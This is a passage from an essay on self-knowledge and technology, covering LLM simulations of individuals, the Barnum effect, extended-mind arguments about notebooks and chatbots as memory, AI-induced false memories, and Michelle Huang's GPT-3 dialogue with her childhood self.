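This makes the criterion problem worse for algorithms fitted to self-ratings. Self-ratings are a fairly good criterion for anxiety, but the person is already the best judge of that trait, so an algorithm has little to add. An outside judge could assess intelligence better than the person can, but an algorithm fitted to self-ratings will reproduce people's flattering mistakes. To correct those mistakes, researchers would have to fit the algorithm to test results or friends' judgments.

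Wright and colleagues did not fit their models this way, but they asked the models to answer the questionnaire as each speaker would, so the target was still the speaker's self-description. Their finding that the scores predict behaviour and mental health is closer to the evidence needed. The University of Michigan says researchers don't yet know whether such scores could predict major outcomes in relationships, education, health or careers better than self-reports do.

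### Predicting a person's answers

Some researchers have tried to simulate the whole person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on society, and based follow-up questions on their answers. Participants then completed surveys, including the General Social Survey, which covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions, and answered the same questions again two weeks later. To simulate each participant, the researchers gave a language model the interview transcript and instructed it to answer as that person would.

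The first version of the study became known for the figure of 85 percent. As *Twin-2K-500* (2025) puts it, the simulations replicated people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people replicated their own answers two weeks later. It is easy to misread this as meaning that the simulations got 85 percent of the answers right. The figure is a ratio:

simulation's agreement with the person ÷ the person's agreement with herself two weeks later

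The current version of the study uses the 2026 model Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations based on the interview matched 69.4 percent of people's answers. When people answered the same questions twice, they matched 79.5 percent of their own answers, which makes the ratio of the two rates 87 percent. Adding survey answers to the interview raises the simulations' agreement to 72.8 percent and the ratio to 92 percent.

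These ratios are less impressive when compared with a baseline that ignores the individual. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer to each question matches 59.3 percent of answers, for a ratio of 75 percent. That baseline is 20.2 percentage points below people's agreement with themselves, and the share of this gap that a simulation closes is more informative than the ratio.

| Source of the predicted answer | Agreement with the person | Ratio to the person's own retest | Share of the distance covered |
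|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The simulations therefore contained a good deal of information about particular people, and almost none of it came from age, sex, race or politics. The researchers had removed survey questions that overlapped substantively with the interview, but they estimate that the transcripts still contain the answers to about one question in ten and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

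Even a ratio above 100 percent wouldn't show that a simulation knew someone better than she knew herself. Suppose that she is in two minds about a question and answers "yes" with probability *p* each time, independently. She will agree with herself with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A simulation that always answers "yes" will agree with her with probability *p*. The simulation's lead is

*p* − [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²] = (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

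which is positive whenever *p* lies between one half and 1. If *p* is 0.8, she matches herself 68 percent of the time and the simulation matches her 80 percent of the time, for a ratio of 118 percent. The simulation has picked up which way she leans and left out her wavering. She may be perfectly aware of both.

Agreement with oneself also measures stability, which is different from self-knowledge. A man who always loses his temper but always describes himself as patient will agree with himself perfectly. If a woman changes her mind about a tax after reading more about it, she will disagree with her earlier answer, even though she knew what she thought both times.

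The simulations were worse at predicting behaviour. Park and colleagues had people play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations based on interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and people's own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The researchers suggest that interviews may reveal how people understand themselves and what they say they value, but not how this translates into behaviour. If so, a simulation will tend to reproduce a person's mistaken picture of herself.

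### One person or people in general

Companies and researchers often call such simulations "digital twins". Peng, Gui and colleagues' *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested twins based on each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities, preferences and background. In 19 studies, the people and their twins answered new questions covering 164 outcomes, which ranged from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation.

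The researchers scored each twin's answer as 1 minus its distance from the person's answer, with distance measured as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, answering 6 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only demographic information and 0.734 when given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. Most of the twins' accuracy therefore didn't come from information about the person.

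The twins did somewhat better at ranking people. Their answers correlated 0.20 with those of their human counterparts, compared with 0.15 for simulations from demographics alone. Peng and colleagues explain how twins can rank people better without being more accurate. Two people with similar backgrounds might rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulations from demographics might answer 3 for both, while their twins might answer 3 and 5. Both methods miss each person by one point, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

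Correlations in this field can also mislead because researchers calculate them in two ways. Suppose everyone rates kindness highly and cruelty low. A simulation that gives those two answers for everybody will closely match each person's pattern of answers, yet it can't distinguish one person from another. According to Peng and colleagues, Park's study correlated answers across questions for each participant, whereas their own study compared participants on each question. Park's method probably explains why simulations based only on demographics reached a correlation of 0.73 for personality in that study, although the simulations' typical error was no smaller than if they had given everyone the average score.

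Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no information about the person than to the person's own. Park's newer simulations based on interviews and surveys did the opposite, matching the individual 73 percent of the time and the generic simulation 64 percent. A better model may explain some of the difference, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not fix the problem in Peng's twins. The similarity between the new questions and what the person has already told the system may matter more. Knowing someone's religion and politics helps a twin predict their answers to a social survey, but helps much less with questions about a luxury handbag.

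This problem has persisted through several generations of models. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) tested whether models could use people's writing to predict their results on personality questionnaires. Many predictions were close to what the models would have predicted for anybody. The paper concludes that a low average error alone is not evidence that a model has captured an individual. Nisbett and Wilson's test for introspection likewise requires a person's self-report to be more accurate than an outsider's guess.

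### Descriptions that fit everyone

People are poor at applying this test to descriptions of themselves. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, a sketch of their character. He asked them to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch described them, and the average was about 4.3. All the students had received the same sketch, which Forer had compiled largely from an astrology book. One of its statements was that they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. Psychologists call this readiness to accept general statements as personal the *Barnum effect*, after the showman P. T. Barnum.

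Forer's students had some reason to accept the sketch, since most people are sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. But they were wrong to treat its truth as evidence that the test had measured something particular to them. If 95 percent of readers would accept a statement whether it came from their own profile or a stranger's, their acceptance doesn't support the method that produced it. The most common answers in Park's survey have the same weakness, since they match well over half of what people say but contain nothing about anyone in particular.

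People seem to believe made-up descriptions of themselves even when the descriptions are attributed to a machine. In *Super-intelligence or superstition?* (2024), Eunhae Lee and colleagues gave 238 people made-up predictions about their behaviour, supposedly derived from AI, astrology or personality psychology. Those who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. People who viewed AI favourably were more likely to find its supposed predictions valid and personal.

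Other researchers have used stage magic to imitate a machine that reads minds. Sabrina Ali, Michael Lifshitz and Amir Raz convinced students in a 2014 study that a mock brain scanner, built partly from an old salon hair dryer, could read their thoughts. In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic* (2023), Jay Olson and colleagues led 59 people to believe that a sham device could detect their deep-seated attitudes, then gave them randomly chosen feedback about their attitude to charity. About 80 percent gave reasons why the feedback was true of them. Their stated attitudes moved towards it, but the amounts they donated did not.

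Those participants found reasons for a statement that was specific, not vague, and picked at random by the researchers, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers found reasons for their choice of stockings. So a reader does not test her profile by thinking of three occasions that fit it. A better test is to have someone mix it with four profiles written for other people and see whether she can pick out her own. She would succeed one time in five by guessing. If readers as a group succeeded more often than that, it would show that the profiles distinguish people, but not whether they match the readers' characters or only their self-images.

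### What a profile leaves out

Some philosophers and social theorists think that even an accurate profile would fall short of self-knowledge. Razinsky argues that people care about what happens to them, connect it with earlier experiences, and keep reinterpreting it, rather than receiving it as data. Razinsky considers this continuing relation to themselves part of what people are. An algorithm can use what a person did and perhaps how her body reacted, but it has no access to what an event meant to her.

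Razinsky's main example comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who realised at 21 that he was gay and has wondered whether an algorithm tracking his eyes on a beach could have discovered this when he was 14. Razinsky replies that the algorithm would have detected something different from what Harari later learned. Whatever struggle or relief Harari felt in recognising himself as gay became part of what being gay was for him, and measuring his eye movements could not have captured that.

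A second argument is based on people's ignorance of themselves. Razinsky accepts that self-knowledge is biased and full of gaps, but holds that these gaps are part of the person. If a man has violent outbursts and hardly admits that he is angry, his denial is as much a part of him as his anger. An algorithm that recorded the outbursts without the denial would misdescribe him. Razinsky concludes that algorithms get further from knowing us as we are as they approach complete knowledge of us.

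That conclusion doesn't follow. The man's friends can know both that he is angry and that he denies it, and they understand him better for knowing both. They can recognize his blindness without sharing it. An algorithm could in principle do something similar by predicting how he will describe himself and how he will behave, and identifying where the two conflict. Current simulations are much better at predicting the description, but that is a practical limit.

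The first argument is stronger, but it applies to only part of what people want to know about themselves. Razinsky grants in a note that people are more likely to learn about their character traits and abilities from outside information, such as other people's views. An observer may well know these better than the person does, as friends did with intelligence in Vazire's study. The best reply to Razinsky is that an algorithm can know particular facts about a person better than she does without knowing what it is like to be her or what the facts mean to her. This reply drops the general claim that algorithms know people better than they know themselves, but keeps the part researchers can test. Razinsky anticipates a similar reply, that data are enough for practical purposes, and answers that the technology industry's ambitions go beyond the practical. That is a fair criticism of the industry,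 but it doesn't show that an algorithm's judgment of someone's temper is wrong.

In *Can Algorithmic Knowledge about the Self Be Critical?*, the sociologist Eran Fisher (2020) is more concerned with what people can do with the result. He compares profiling with psychoanalysis. Both assume that people lack direct access to their true selves, and both examine what people do rather than what they think of themselves. But an analyst has a theory of why people act as they do, and works out an interpretation in conversation with the patient, who can reflect on it and change. A profiling algorithm has no such theory and its workings are hidden, so it gives people a prediction but little to reflect on.

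Language models have made this contrast less sharp since Fisher wrote. A chatbot can present a profile in ordinary words, point to the messages that support it and discuss objections. Its explanation may be invented after the fact, as happened with the smooth justifications of Fowler's grades, but a user can still argue with it, which she can't do with a list of weighted Likes.

In *Artificial intelligence and identity* (2024), Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch examine how algorithms represent people. Philosophers usually explain what makes someone the same person over time by the continuity of her body, psychology or life story. Machine-learning systems give these no special weight and use whatever properties help with prediction, including many that nobody would mention in saying who they are. Bjerring and Busch call the result the "statistical individual". Suppose a woman stops buying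 cigarettes the week after her father dies of lung cancer. She sees the two events as connected, but a shop's algorithm may record only that she now resembles other customers who don't smoke. Its predictions could still be right, but she would have to supply the connection herself to learn much about her life from them.

### Taking a profile to heart

Once a person makes the connection, the profile may change her. In *Technology, Personal Information, and Identity*, Leuenberger starts from the view that people partly create themselves through the stories they tell about their lives. Technology can contribute to these stories in three ways. It supplies single data points, such as a temperature of 39 degrees, which means something different to a man about to miss a friend's wedding than to a worker who can't afford a day off. It also supplies patterns, including personality traits, which people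 can use to reinterpret their past and imagine their future. Finally, it supplies ready-made pieces of story, such as an old text message that ends a relationship.

Personality profiles mostly supply patterns. In Leuenberger's example, a system tells someone that he is egoistic, and because people disapprove of egoism, he sets out to change. The label then gives him a goal as well as a description. If he succeeds, the profile will have helped to make itself false, whereas another man might take it as permission and become more selfish. (The second case is a self-fulfilling reading.)

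Leuenberger also argues that seemingly objective information further constrains the stories people tell about themselves. A self-narrative has to avoid gross factual errors, so nobody can reasonably claim to be Napoleon, but people may emphasise and interpret the same events differently. A profile that looks like a measurement can narrow this freedom. That is sometimes welcome, because some people's stories flatter them. But a score is harder to contest than a friend's opinion of someone's character, because friends can discuss examples and change their minds.

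How much weight a profile deserves in such a story depends on its accuracy. Suppose an algorithm tells a woman that she is less agreeable than average, and she begins to blame herself for old quarrels. If the algorithm is as accurate as the average Facebook prediction, and if everyone's self-ratings were correct, about 39 percent of the people who received that result would be more agreeable than average.

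## Memories kept in notebooks, phones and chatbots

A woman whose profile describes her as disagreeable may want to check that claim against her old quarrels. If she remembers them poorly, she can scroll through her messages, look at photographs from the time, or ask a chatbot what she told it then. Most people would call these records evidence about her past. Some philosophers go further and say that a record can become part of a person's memory if the person relies on it closely enough. On that view, she could sometimes find out what she believes by reading a screen, and anyone who edited the record might be altering her mind.

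### Otto's notebook

Philosophers call this view the extended mind. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) introduces it with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her head, which takes about a second, or press a button, which takes about a third of that time. Players press the button partly to help them work out whether a shape will fit. If a chip in a player's brain turned the shapes, people would readily count this as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside her skull. Under their *parity principle*, a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens elsewhere.

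Clark and Chalmers then apply the principle to memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in the notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, available for her to use. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry was just as available to him.

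Clark and Chalmers reject the alternative view that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. They argue that it adds a needless step to the explanation of everything he does. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address.

Clark and Chalmers do not count every note as a belief. They point out that Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook, finds the information easily, and automatically trusts what he reads. The entries are also there because he consciously accepted them in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether this past endorsement is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. Their doubt matters for phones and chatbots, which store a great deal that their users never approved.

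A 2018 review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes several attempts to apply these conditions. Isaac Record and Boaz Miller examined how drivers navigate by phone and concluded that the phone fails the requirement of automatic trust, because people who use technology often have a responsibility to check it. J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup argue that Otto also needs grounds for regarding his notebook as reliable. He can't get them from the notebook without circular reasoning, or from his own failing memory. The reviewer notes that most theories of knowledge face a similar problem, and Inga couldn't vouch for her memory without relying on it either.

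Kenneth Aizawa tests the idea with an imagined exam. One student learns the material, while another secretly copies it onto cards, reads the answers from them and gets the same mark. When the professor questions the second student, he protests that the cards meet the conditions for being part of his mind, but she fails him anyway. The reviewer suggests that education may have special rules about what earns credit. This seems right, since an exam is supposed to test what students can do without cards, and Otto isn't being tested on what he can do without his notebook.

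However, these conditions create a problem for self-knowledge, because the more automatically someone trusts a record, the stronger the case that it is part of her mind, and the less likely she is to notice when it is wrong.

### Looking up one's own beliefs

Suppose a friend asks Otto where he *believes* the museum is, and Otto reads his notebook and answers, "I believe it's on 53rd Street." Schwengerer, in *Extending Introspection*, asks what kind of self-knowledge this is. It resembles introspection, because Otto goes straight to the place where he keeps the belief. But the friend could read the page over Otto's shoulder and learn the same fact in the same way, so Otto's access is no more reliable than the friend's and is not peculiar to him.

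On the extended view, Otto's notebook entry is part of the belief he is looking for, so he isn't inferring that belief from his behaviour either. By contrast, someone who infers that a man wants Barcelona to win because he shouts at the television is relying on evidence of the desire, not the desire itself. Otto also doesn't need to remember making the entry or recognise his handwriting, and a typed note on a phone would have no handwriting to recognise.

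Schwengerer therefore proposes a separate kind of self-knowledge, modelled on Byrne's version of the transparency method. Otto follows the rule "if you read *p* in your notebook, believe that you believe *p*". He can follow it reliably because the notebook is easy to consult. The resulting belief is always true because he automatically accepts what he reads, and so believes *p* as soon as he has read it. The friend can follow a similar rule about Otto, but isn't guaranteed access to the notebook. Otto also knows, having just read the entry, that he has the museum in mind at that moment, which the friend can't tell from the page.

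Schwengerer applies the same reasoning to Paul Smart's example of a man who keeps his notes online and reads them through augmented-reality glasses. Even if the FBI watched him through the glasses and knew more of his beliefs than he did, it would have to guess which of those beliefs he was thinking about.

This guarantee covers only what Otto believes now. Reading the entry makes his answer true by giving him the belief, so the rule works just as well if someone has altered it. If he reads "51st Street" and accepts it, he correctly reports that he believes the museum is on 51st Street. He can't learn from the rule whether he believed this yesterday, and the transparency method has the same limit. The rule therefore doesn't help a woman who consults her old messages to find out what she used to think about her sister.

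### Notes about feelings and desires

In *Extended Self-Knowledge* (Carter and Pritchard, 2018), Otto writes down his beliefs, feelings and desires in his notebook before he forgets them, and looks them up later. The notebook seems to remove everything special about the first-person perspective. Otto has to read it to know his own mind, anyone else can read it too, and if something important depended on his answer, his friends would want to see the page.

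Carter and Pritchard reply that these doubts depend on assuming knowledge has to come from processes inside the head. If Otto uses his notebook as smoothly and uncritically as other people use their memories, they argue, his access is as direct as theirs and his word deserves as much weight. They admit that a notebook isn't private, but point out that privacy isn't among the most widely accepted conditions for introspection. Those conditions are that introspection is about mental states, and that the states are one's own and part of one's current mental life.

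The requirement about current mental life causes more trouble than Carter and Pritchard allow. A note of the museum's address stays correct until the museum moves, but "I want to leave my job" can be out of date by the morning. An entry about a desire also doesn't motivate Otto as the desire itself would. He may read that he wants to leave his job and feel no wish to go. He has then learned something about his past, and would be wrong to conclude that he still wants to leave.

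Carter and Pritchard rightly stress that records of the past avoid some of the distortions of memory. People recall beliefs that stand out more easily than ordinary ones, and they recall more of their personal beliefs from adolescence and early adulthood than from other periods. They also tend to think they predicted what later happened, and to remember their own intentions in a flattering way. Once written, a journal app entry stamped with the time and place isn't subject to these distortions. The students in Bem and McConnell's experiment, who reported their new opinion as the one they had held a week earlier, could have corrected themselves by reading a note from that week.

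If other people can read someone's beliefs off a page, the presumption that she is right about her own mind might seem to pass to them. In *Extended mentality and ascriptive authority*, Winokur (2024) argues that extended minds threaten the popular explanations of the claim that nobody else can match or surpass a person's authority about her own mind, but that a less popular explanation can still support it. McGeer's idea of commitment suggests one way in which Otto's position would remain special. When he says that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street, he commits himself to acting accordingly, and others can ask him for his reasons. His wife may read the same page aloud more accurately than he does, but she is only reporting on him and can't make up his mind for him.

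### Whose mind is in the notebook

Brie Gertler, in *The Narrow Mind*, thinks Clark and Chalmers's view leads to absurd results. She imagines that Otto shares his notebook with his twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and that each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. On Clark and Chalmers's view, a single entry is then a belief of both brothers, so their minds overlap. Ingo also has the same access to these beliefs as Otto does, which conflicts with the idea that people know their own minds in a way that others can't.

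A defender could reply that Ingo needs extra information, since he has to know that the notebook plays the right role in Otto's life. Gertler answers with a case in which someone replaces Otto's notebook for an hour with a copy that differs only in placing the museum on 51st Street. An hour is too short for the copy to become part of Otto's mind, so his *standing* belief, the one he has even when he isn't thinking about it, is still that the museum is on 53rd Street. If Otto consults the copy to find out what he believes, he gets his standing belief wrong. Otto therefore relies on the same assumption as Ingo, that the notebook is the right one.

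Schwengerer and Gertler agree that after reading the copy, Otto knows that he now believes the museum is on 51st Street. Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook entries are on a par with standing beliefs stored in his brain, and concludes that neither belongs to his self in the strict sense, which includes only the thoughts, feelings and sensations he is having at the moment.

Clark and Chalmers had anticipated this position and objected that it reduces a person to a bundle of passing states with little to connect them. Gertler replies that a common cause can connect the states, just as cars form a group because they come from one factory, although the factory isn't a car. That might explain why a person's thoughts are all his, but the view is a problem for anyone interested in substantial self-knowledge, because it places lasting beliefs, values and traits outside the self. Her example of the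 switched notebook is convincing even without the rest of her view. Someone who learns about her own mind from a record needs the right record, and she usually just assumes she has it.

In *Why the Self Does Not Extend*, Harris (2020) allows that minds may extend but denies that selves do. The argument starts from a puzzle about personal identity. If surgeons put each half of a man's brain into a different body, both people who woke up might remember his life. They would be two people, so they couldn't both be him. Many philosophers therefore hold that a later person is identical to an earlier one only if the earlier person's life hasn't branched in this way.

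Harris finds a similar branching when Otto starts using his notebook. The biological man still exists, with his poor memory, and looks things up. If there is also a larger individual made up of the man and the notebook, both continue the life of the earlier Otto, so the larger one can't simply be him. Harris thinks the same branching occurs in every supposed case of an extended self, because the larger system always depends on a biological person who still exists. Any extended beliefs might then belong to the larger individual and not to Otto.

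The argument counts the man without his notebook as a second person, but he might be only part of the first. After a kidney transplant, nobody thinks there are two people, the patient and the patient minus the new kidney. Harris could reply that a body absorbs a kidney but not a notebook. That reply assumes part of what it has to prove, because people who believe in extended selves deny that the self ends at the body. Harris also suggests that the answer may matter less than it seems, because taking Otto's notebook could be as serious as an assault even if the notebook isn't part of him.

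### Remembering with objects and other people

Few people depend on one notebook as Otto does. They remember some things unaided, some with the help of a photograph and some only after talking to a relative. Distributed cognition suits these cases better than a strict boundary does, because it holds that remembering can be spread to varying degrees over people, objects and brains.

In *Varieties of the extended self*, Heersmink describes a couple trying to recall the name of a show they saw on their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. Neither could name it when asked separately. Then the wife mentioned that John Hanson was in it, the husband said "Desert Song", and she recognised the title at once. Photographs, souvenirs, concert tickets and journals can prompt memories in a similar way, and Heersmink calls them "evocative objects".

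Heersmink uses such cases to argue that the self is partly distributed too. In the narrative sense, a person's self consists of memories of her life organised into a story. Some of those memories depend jointly on her brain and things around her, so her self is spread over those things as well. Heersmink doesn't claim that her experience extends beyond her head, so he can accept that only a living organism feels anything. Lynne Rudder Baker objected that people would become "temporary hybrids", changing whenever they picked up or put down an object. Heersmink replies that a spouse or a box of photographs can stay in someone's life for decades and may give her story more stability than her brain does.

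A critic can still say that the photograph causes remembering without being part of the memory. Heersmink's examples don't rule this out, since the wife's remark would have helped her husband just as much if it had merely jogged his memory. But a false photograph can mislead its owner whether or not it is part of the memory.

As Osler explains, Heersmink treats distribution as a matter of degree. A record is more closely tied to someone's memory the easier it is to reach, the more it is tailored to her, and the more it changes how she remembers. The record's "transparency" also matters, meaning that she can use it without thinking about it, not that she can see how it works. The table applies these dimensions to three kinds of record.

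| Dimension | Paper diary | Photo library on a phone | Chatbot that remembers past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of access | Often in a drawer at home, and slow to search | Nearly always to hand, and quick to search | Nearly always to hand, and answers ordinary questions |
| Personalisation | She wrote every entry | Her own pictures, including many she never meant to keep | Her own remarks, but software selects what to use |
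| Transparency in use | She has to find and read the page | She recognises a picture at a glance | Asking feels like ordinary conversation |
| Change in how she remembers | Writing makes her put events into words | Pictures bring back how things looked | It can combine remarks made years apart and interpret them |

By these standards, a chatbot could become more closely integrated with someone's memory than a diary is. Osler imagines a version of Otto who asks a chatbot to remind him of things he has told it, and notes that many popular chatbots already draw on past conversations. If she had told ChatGPT that she was trying to be a better sister and later asked how to spend a free weekend, it might suggest visiting her sister in London.

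However, these dimensions measure how much a person depends on a record, not how accurate it is. A chatbot also does worse than a diary on past endorsement, because a diarist has accepted each sentence at least once, while a chatbot may rely on a summary its user has never read. If a woman complains after one bad evening that her sister never listens, the chatbot might treat the remark as a settled fact in later conversations.

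### When the record changes

Robert Clowes's updated version of Otto's story shows a risk that such dependence can bring. As Osler describes it, Cloud-Otto has early Alzheimer's disease and keeps his favourite places in New York in an app. The company then introduces a paid subscription. Without telling Otto, it stops storing personal preferences in the free version and recommends popular tourist spots instead. Otto follows the new list, believing it is his own.

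Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had inserted in his notebook, but they don't answer. If availability and automatic trust were enough for belief, the company would have changed Cloud-Otto's beliefs by updating its app, before he had looked at the new list. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result, because he never accepted those entries. He may come to believe them when he reads them, but then the company has persuaded him of something new while he thinks he is remembering. This is a good reason to keep the endorsement condition, which Clark and Chalmers doubted, at least for records that other people can change.

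In *Relational Equality for Extended Minds*, Matilda Carter (2025) argues that if minds do extend, people have an interest in surroundings that support their thinking and in "extended mental authenticity". An app that quietly replaces a man's preferences with recommendations that profit its maker seems to go against both interests.

A record can mislead even when every item in it is genuine. Osler cites Apple's photo app, which groups pictures into short films. A film of family Christmases set to sentimental music suggests a loving and supportive family. But the software may have left out the angry faces, and perhaps nobody took photographs during the arguments.

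This effect can be strong. If half the hours a family spent together at Christmas were happy, and someone took a picture in 30 percent of the happy hours but only 5 percent of the unhappy ones, about 86 percent of the photographed hours would be happy. If the app then left out half of the unhappy photographed hours, the happy share in the film would rise to 92 percent. Someone who judged her childhood Christmases by the film would greatly overestimate how happy they were, even though nobody had altered the pictures.

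Regina Fabry uses the term *narrative gaslighting* for cases in which someone undermines a person's confidence in her ability to tell her own story reliably, for example by disputing what she remembers or how she interprets it. Osler suggests that a phone can have a similar effect. A woman who remembers a relationship as abusive may start to doubt herself when the pictures on her phone all depict love and care. This is gaslighting only in an extended sense, because nobody is disputing her account, but she could still lose confidence in a true story. Other records may help her stay confident. A message she sent to a friend on the night of an argument is better evidence about that night than a holiday photograph, because she wrote it to describe what had happened.

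Algorithms can also influence what gets recorded. In another of Osler's examples, TikTok detects that she has watched more pottery videos than usual and shows her more of them, until a passing interest becomes part of how she sees herself. She calls this "narrative railroading". It isn't always harmful, since people also discover lasting interests by accident. But it makes a viewing history weaker evidence of what someone likes, because the history partly reflects the platform's earlier guesses about her.

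Experiments have shown that AI systems can give people false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024), Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a crime. Some then answered questions about it, including five misleading ones, from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a language-model chatbot. The language-model chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as a control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in about 36 percent of their responses. A week later, its users had just as many false memories and were still more confident in them than the control group was.

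In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether AI-altered images and videos cause false memories. They showed 200 people a set of images. After an unrelated task, each group saw either the original images again, versions edited by AI, AI-generated videos of the originals, or AI-generated videos of the edited versions. Videos of edited images had the largest effect. People who saw them had about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and were 1.19 times as confident in those memories.

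The two experiments show that a person can't detect a distorted memory by asking herself how sure she feels. They can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary photo app or chatbot distorts people's memories of their lives, because neither experiment tested such memories and the first used questions designed to mislead.

Clark is more hopeful about the technology. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he compares current fears with Plato's worry that writing would weaken people's memories, and argues that humans have always built thinking systems out of brains and tools. He also says that people will need to get better at judging what to trust and when. This is sensible advice, but it does not fit easily with the example of Otto, who trusts his notebook without question. A user who keeps checking what her chatbot tells her about her past will be better protected against errors,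 but the chatbot will count less clearly as part of her mind under the 1998 conditions.

### Being steadied by the past, or held to it

Constant checking isn't always possible, and sometimes the record is more trustworthy than the person reading it. Osler describes Anna Bortolan's argument that stored memories can support people with depression, who may temporarily lose their sense of who they are. Someone in a depressive episode may think that she has always felt this way and always will. A mood tracker might show her that earlier episodes passed within a few weeks. She can see this without feeling hopeful, and it gives her some reason to expect that the present episode will pass too.

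Like the symptom logs of women with endometriosis, the tracker holds her earlier reports, which her present mood can't change. But Bortolan's case is a philosophical argument and doesn't show how many people would find such a record comforting. Someone who is very low might notice only how often the episodes have come back.

Osler raises the opposite possibility. A man who has been depressed for many years may have many diaries, artworks and mood records from that time. If he begins to recover, these may make it harder for him to form a new story in which he is happy. Even if they are accurate, they keep in view a part of his life that he would do better to let fade. Osler concludes that a more detailed and reliable record isn't always a better basis for a self-narrative.

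Both people have accurate records but need them for different purposes. The woman wants to know whether her low mood is likely to last, and her past is good evidence about that. The man is trying to change, and his past can't show for certain whether he will succeed. If he treats ten years of entries as proof of what he is really like, he may give up the activities that were helping him, and the old description could become true again.

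The kind of record also matters. A diary stays closed until its owner opens it, so the recovering man can put his on a high shelf and still have it if he needs it. A chatbot with a memory may use what he told it two years ago when he asks about his weekend, and suggest a quiet one at home.

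## Talking to a simulation of one's past or future self

In 2022, the artist Michelle Huang got a language model to answer as her childhood self rather than as an assistant. She had written in diaries every day or two from age 7 to 18. She gave some of the entries to OpenAI's GPT-3, then typed questions to her younger self. Her Twitter posts about it went viral that November.

### What Huang supplied

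Huang transcribed one stack of diaries word for word, but a larger stack remained. In *AI for wonder*, an interview published by the note-taking app Mem, she explains that transcribing everything would have taken until 2025, so she selected entries instead. She included some mundane ones but favoured those that clearly set out her view of the world. Most were from when she was between 10 and 14. Her earliest diaries were largely about an online game, and in the later ones she sounded jaded, more like an "angsty adolescent" than the child she wanted to talk to.

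She arranged the text as a script. As she told Marketplace in *How AI can connect you with your inner child* (2022), she supplied the diary entries and the lines for "present Michelle", and GPT-3 filled in the lines for "younger Michelle". When she asked about favourite memories, the replies described events from the diaries. When she asked for a favourite colour, the reply was correctly blue, although she had never stated it in the diaries. Another reply named mental health advocacy as the issue that bothered younger Michelle, although Huang had taken up that cause only in the previous two or three years. Younger Michelle also chose love over freedom, on the grounds that freedom can be lonely.

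Huang also asked the girl whether she was happy with how Huang had turned out. Marginal Revolution's *Chatting with yourself* (2022) quotes the start of the reply: "I'm honestly proud of you for everything you've accomplished". Huang teared up. In high school, she had felt crushed whenever she wondered whether her eight-year-old self would be proud of her. She told Marketplace that she knew she was talking to a "hologram" of who she had been, but that the exchange had helped her change some of the stories she told herself about her past.

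### Training a model and prompting it

Huang put diary entries into the prompt, the text that a model is given to continue, so the model wasn't quite "trained" on her diaries, as she described it. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. They can later train it further on a smaller collection, such as one person's diaries, which changes the weights again. Putting entries in the prompt doesn't change the weights. The entries affect the reply only while they are in the prompt, and a new conversation starts without them.

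Prompts could not hold much text in 2022. *Synthesizing Introspection*, a critique Eryk Salvaggio published in Cybernetic Forests about two weeks after Huang's posts, points out that Huang gave GPT-3 only 13,000 characters at a time, or roughly 2,300 words. If she had written 100 words every other day for 11 years, her diaries would contain about 200,000 words, and each reply would have drawn on about 1 percent of them. The rest of each reply, including its grammar, tone and imitation of how a kind child talks, came from other people's writing, and Salvaggio mentions Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg, Reddit and Twitter as sources.

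He also gave GPT-3 a version of Huang's prompt without the diaries. The resulting letter was so similar to hers that he concluded the diaries had not meaningfully personalised the output. That is convincing for the letter, but it doesn't hold for every reply. GPT-3 couldn't have learned Huang's favourite memories from Reddit, and a few words in a prompt can matter a great deal, even to a model trained on billions of words. If one entry mentions a sister called Anna, for example, the model can use her name.

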